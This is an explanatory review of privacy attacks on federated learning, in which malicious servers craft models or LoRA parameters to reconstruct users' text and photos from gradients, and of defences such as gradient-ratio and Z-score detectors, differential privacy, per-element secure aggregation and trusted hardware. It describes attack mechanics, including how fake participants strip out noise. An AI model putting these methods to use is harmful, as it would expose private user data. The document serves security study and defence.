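Few users now train a whole language model. Most adapt a pretrained one to a task, often with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains only pairs of small matrices added to them. LoRA removes much of what the attacks rely on. The embedding table is frozen, so its gradient no longer reveals the words, and the rank of the small matrices (their shorter side) limits how many tokens *DAGER* can handle. Petrov and colleagues scored 94 to 95 at a rank of 256, which they regard as standard for LLaMa-2. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, put typical ranks between 1 and 64, and at those ranks *DAGER* fails on all but very short texts.

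*MineGrad* gets around this with a malicious server that supplies both the pretrained model and the LoRA parameters. The server sets them so that each column of a small matrix captures the token at one position, and spreads the positions over several blocks. With a rank of 4, four blocks are enough for a sequence of 16 tokens. At this length, the attack recovered text perfectly or nearly perfectly on five datasets with BERT-Base and two versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and did somewhat worse with BERT-Large. It recovered 98% to nearly 100% of tokens in batches of eight sequences, and between 42% and 52% in batches of 64.

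This makes the model useless for its official task because it always predicts the same class. If a user's text belongs to that class, the gradient is zero and the server must try a different class in the next round. Sami and colleagues argue that users rarely watch training that runs in the background, and that the server may already have the text by the time anyone notices the poor accuracy.

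## Does federated learning protect privacy without further safeguards?

Geiping and his coauthors argue that federated learning alone does not protect privacy. A user's device has to train whatever model the server sends, and the server can choose one that leaves single photos or sentences intact in a sum over thousands. Averaging therefore guarantees no privacy by itself, because the server controls how much the average hides. Secure aggregation conceals the separate updates, but the server reads the data from their sum. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl and colleagues conclude that the protocol then amounts to "secure shuffling", which hides only whose data the server has obtained.

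This argument is about whether federated learning guarantees privacy without further safeguards, and one working attack is enough to show that it doesn't. The critics mostly dispute how much danger real users face.

Fowl and colleagues claim in *Decepticons* that the single malicious round their attack needs is "not detectable after the fact". That holds only if nobody keeps a copy of the model. Boenisch and colleagues suggest that servers commit to each model in a public ledger, so that users can check that they all received the same one. A malicious model could pass this check if everyone received it, but the server could no longer deny having sent it.

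*Decepticons* also considers a keyboard already in use, where each user's update covered an average of 400 four-word sentences, and describes this amount of text as "well within the range" of the attack. That seems right for a single user. If each of the 1,600 words is one token and the tokens land at random in the 36,864 bins of the smallest GPT-2, about 96% of them are alone in their bin. But if secure aggregation combines the updates of 50 such users, the low end of a typical round, there are 80,000 words and only about 11% are alone. The claim is therefore convincing if the server sees each update separately, but much less so if the updates are aggregated, unless the server filters for chosen phrases as Chu and colleagues do.

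### Is a malicious server a realistic assumption?

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of security survey), rank the assumptions behind published attacks from level 0, which any server meets, to level 5. They put malicious servers at level 5 and call the assumption "over-assumed", because users could easily notice the server's tampering. They did not test whether users could notice it, since all their experiments concern an honest-but-curious server that searches for images whose gradient matches the user's.

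Their evidence is strong for that server. When users took four local training steps, no reconstruction of a small photo remained recognisable by their measure. The attacks worked well only on photos below 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and mostly early in training. In one setup, rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. These results don't contradict Geiping and his coauthors, who turned to malicious servers because passive attacks fail on large batches.

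According to one of the survey's theorems, if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, two different batches can produce the same gradient, so an attacker cannot always recover the whole batch. The theorem applies to the one-shot attack, where the 16,384 photos contain about 2.5 billion numbers and the ResNet-18 has nearly 12 million parameters, yet the server still copied one photo exactly. *Decepticons* leaves the model's architecture unchanged, so it is less conspicuous than Du and colleagues suggest when they describe it as inserting new modules.

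Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, tested nine attacks in a simulated federation whose users took several local training steps. They conclude that none could effectively breach users' data, even without a defence. The imprint module did best, but it made the shared model train much worse, a drawback for an operator who also wants a useful model. The study did not test fishing or *Decepticons*, which leave the model's architecture unchanged and allow the server to restore normal parameters after one round.

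Geiping and his coauthors used public data such as ImageNet photos and Wikipedia articles and did not attack a live service. Their experiments show what a server could do but do not establish whether any operator has done it.

### Can users detect a tampered model?

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, make the most detailed case that users can protect themselves. They argue that no attack can be both highly effective and hard to detect.

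They think an added layer should fail at once, because standard software loads the server's parameters into a model that the device has already defined. If that model lacks the layer the parameters belong to, the software reports an error or ignores them. This protects users of an app that ships with a fixed architecture, but not if the attacker is an outside developer who designed the architecture, which is the case *Robbing the Fed* addresses. The imprint module can also train like any other layer until the server sends the malicious parameters.

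Attacks that change only parameters leave other traces. *Decepticons*, for instance, sets some attention weights to zero and makes others copy their input unchanged, and a device could look for both. To catch fishing, a device can compare the gradients of its own examples before it sends anything. For each layer it computes

size of the largest single gradient ÷ combined size of all the others,

and treats a result above 1 as suspicious. In a batch of 100 photos with equally large gradients, the result is 1/99, or about 0.01. If one goldfish photo counts 999 times as much as each of the others, it is 999/99, or about 10. In Wang and Li's experiment, fishing raised the highest value in the network from 0.03 to infinity. The same test missed the imprint module, where the values stayed near zero. No single photo dominates the gradient in that attack.

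Other researchers have since designed an attack to be less conspicuous than these. Wang and Li accept that inspecting parameters and gradients largely fails to detect it, but argue that it would not work under realistic training conditions. They say it depends on batch normalisation, a component that many newer networks have replaced, and that several local training steps would overwrite the server's settings. Both arguments are plausible, but Wang and Li tested neither. The argument about local steps is also weaker against the imprint module, whose fedAVG version still worked with eight local steps, though a real phone may take many more.

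Wang and Li also built a general detector. Before the real training starts, the device trains the model it has received for five steps on 128 of its own examples. It records the mean, the spread and the largest value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually alter, along with the outputs of some normalisation layers. For each of these statistics it computes

Z = (current value − mean of earlier values) ÷ standard deviation of earlier values,

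and it sits out the round if any Z exceeds a threshold. The check took less than a second. For an untampered network, the scores stayed below 4,000 throughout training. Fishing pushed one score for the final layer's biases to nearly 100 billion after a single step.

The gap is very large, but the simpler ratio already detects fishing. Wang and Li report no false-alarm rate, and no detection results for the imprint module, *Decepticons* or the less conspicuous attack. They measured the time on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. The scores for the untampered network come from ordinary training in one place. In federated learning, the data differ from user to user, which could make normal scores vary more.

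Geiping and his coauthors had expected defences of this kind. A device could search for the imprint module's identical rows, but the server could hide them by adding a little noise to each or mixing in ordinary rows. Auditors who attack the model may also miss the problem. When Fowl and colleagues ran Geiping's 2020 search on a network that contained the module, it did not easily find the weakness that simple subtraction exploits. *Decepticons* concludes that inspection always has to "catch up" with new attacks, because there are too many ways to hide an attack among a transformer's parameters.

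That is a good reason not to treat inspection as a guarantee, but inspection may still be a useful deterrent. A company that attacks its own customers has to get past the check on every phone it targets, and one user who saves the model could expose the attack. Inspection is less of a deterrent to an intruder who needs only one round.

### Adding noise

A defence that does not depend on recognising the attack has to limit what an update can reveal whatever model the server sends. Local differential privacy does this. The device scales the update down if it exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise before sending it. A procedure M of this kind is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one data point and any set S of possible results,

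P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a particular photo in the data as without it. The server then cannot reliably detect that the photo was there, let alone reconstruct it.

Having each user add noise makes the model less accurate. If 10,000 users each add noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √10,000 × σ, or 100σ. A server that everyone trusted could add noise just once, with standard deviation σ. Boenisch and colleagues expect that enough local noise would ruin the model. Fowl and colleagues consider differential privacy more promising than inspection, but note that it reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. If Wen and colleagues are right about outliers, these may be the same people the fishing attack exposes first.

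Adding a small amount of noise to the gradient gives little protection. In *Robbing the Fed*, photos remained visible after the researchers added noise of 0.01. The server divides one noisy number by another, which can badly distort a photo's overall brightness, but people can still recognise a photo that is too dark or too bright. The 0.01 figure does not apply to other systems, because protection depends on the size of the noise relative to the largest update a device may send.

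Google has mostly added the noise on the server. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that the company had trained and launched more than thirty Gboard language models this way, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε between 0.994 and 13.69. D and D′ here differ by everything one device contributes, which is a stricter standard than a difference of one data point. But the upper end of the range is a weak guarantee, since e^13.69 is about 880,000. The guarantees also cover only what the finished model reveals, and they hold only if the server actually adds the noise. Boenisch and colleagues argue that this approach does not protect against a malicious server, because the server sees the updates or their sum before any noise is added.

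In a third arrangement, each phone adds a little noise and secure aggregation combines it, so only the combined noise has to be large enough. If 1,000 phones contribute equally, each phone's noise has about 3% of the total's standard deviation. A malicious server can exploit this by filling the rest of the round with fake participants that send zeros and add no noise. The sum is then one real user's update with about 3% of the intended noise. Boenisch and colleagues point out that researchers have already introduced manipulated participants into a real federated system.

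Google used this arrangement for a model that helps Android users select text. According to Daly and colleagues, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, so the company relied on empirical tests of what the model had memorised. The researchers describe scalable protection against fake participants as an open problem.

### Withholding values that few users contribute

Many attacks work because only one user has a non-zero value at some entry of the update, so the sum at that entry is that user's value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) modifies secure aggregation so that the server learns the sum at an entry only if at least t users contributed to it. Each phone adds extra masks to its non-zero entries. A small group of other users, the decryptors, can also compute these masks.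 The server tells the decryptors which users contributed to each entry, and they release the masks only for entries with at least t contributors. If the server invents contributors, the released masks do not match those in the sum, and the entry stays unreadable.

In a simulation with 256 users and updates of five million entries, a tenth of them protected, the change added 7.6 seconds of computing time per round. In a test with 100 users and images of handwritten digits, the change lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most when all users had similar data. Accuracy fell by up to five points when each user had only two of the ten digits and t was 20 or 30, because fewer users then contributed to the same entries.

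Suimon and colleagues did not run any attacks against their protocol, and it probably would not stop the basic imprint module. Suppose t is 20, 40 users have an image above one brightness threshold, and 39 of those users have an image above the next threshold. Both sums have enough contributors, so the server receives both, and the difference between them is the remaining user's image. The protocol should do better against Pasquini and colleagues' attack, which suppresses the gradients of everyone except the target, and against the fedAVG version of the module, where each row responds only to images in its own bin.

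The protocol also reveals to the server which protected entries each user filled. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk and protect only selected layers. But if they extended the protection to a language model's embedding table, the server would learn which words each user had typed, information that ordinary secure aggregation hides.

### Trusted hardware

Adding noise on the server reduces accuracy the least but requires users to trust the server. Daly and colleagues propose letting phones verify the server instead, using trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that hide a program's data from the machine's owner and can prove which program is running.

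Each phone encrypts its data before uploading it. A program called the ledger holds the decryption key and runs in a trusted execution environment. Before uploading, the phone checks that the ledger runs published code on genuine hardware. The phone also attaches a policy stating how its data may be used. The ledger gives decryption keys only to programs that comply with the policy, for example one that trains a model and releases it only with differentially private noise. Under such a policy, a malicious model should gain the operator little, because the updates never leave the protected environment and the noise masks what is released. The approach also allows larger models, since phones can train only about 10 to 20 million parameters and the server can compute the gradients instead.

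Gboard has since adopted this kind of design. Its security depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues warn that hardware flaws could expose private data even if everything else works. Side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes, could do the same. The policies must also remain simple enough for outside researchers to check, which is difficult when the training is spread over many machines.

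The design sends data off the phone, although in encrypted form, and so gives up the feature that originally defined federated learning. Daly and colleagues therefore propose a new definition based on users' control over their data and over the programs that may process them. They add that calling a system federated "is not (and has never been) sufficient" to describe how private it is. Boenisch and colleagues advise people not to take part if they do not want to reveal their data to the operator.
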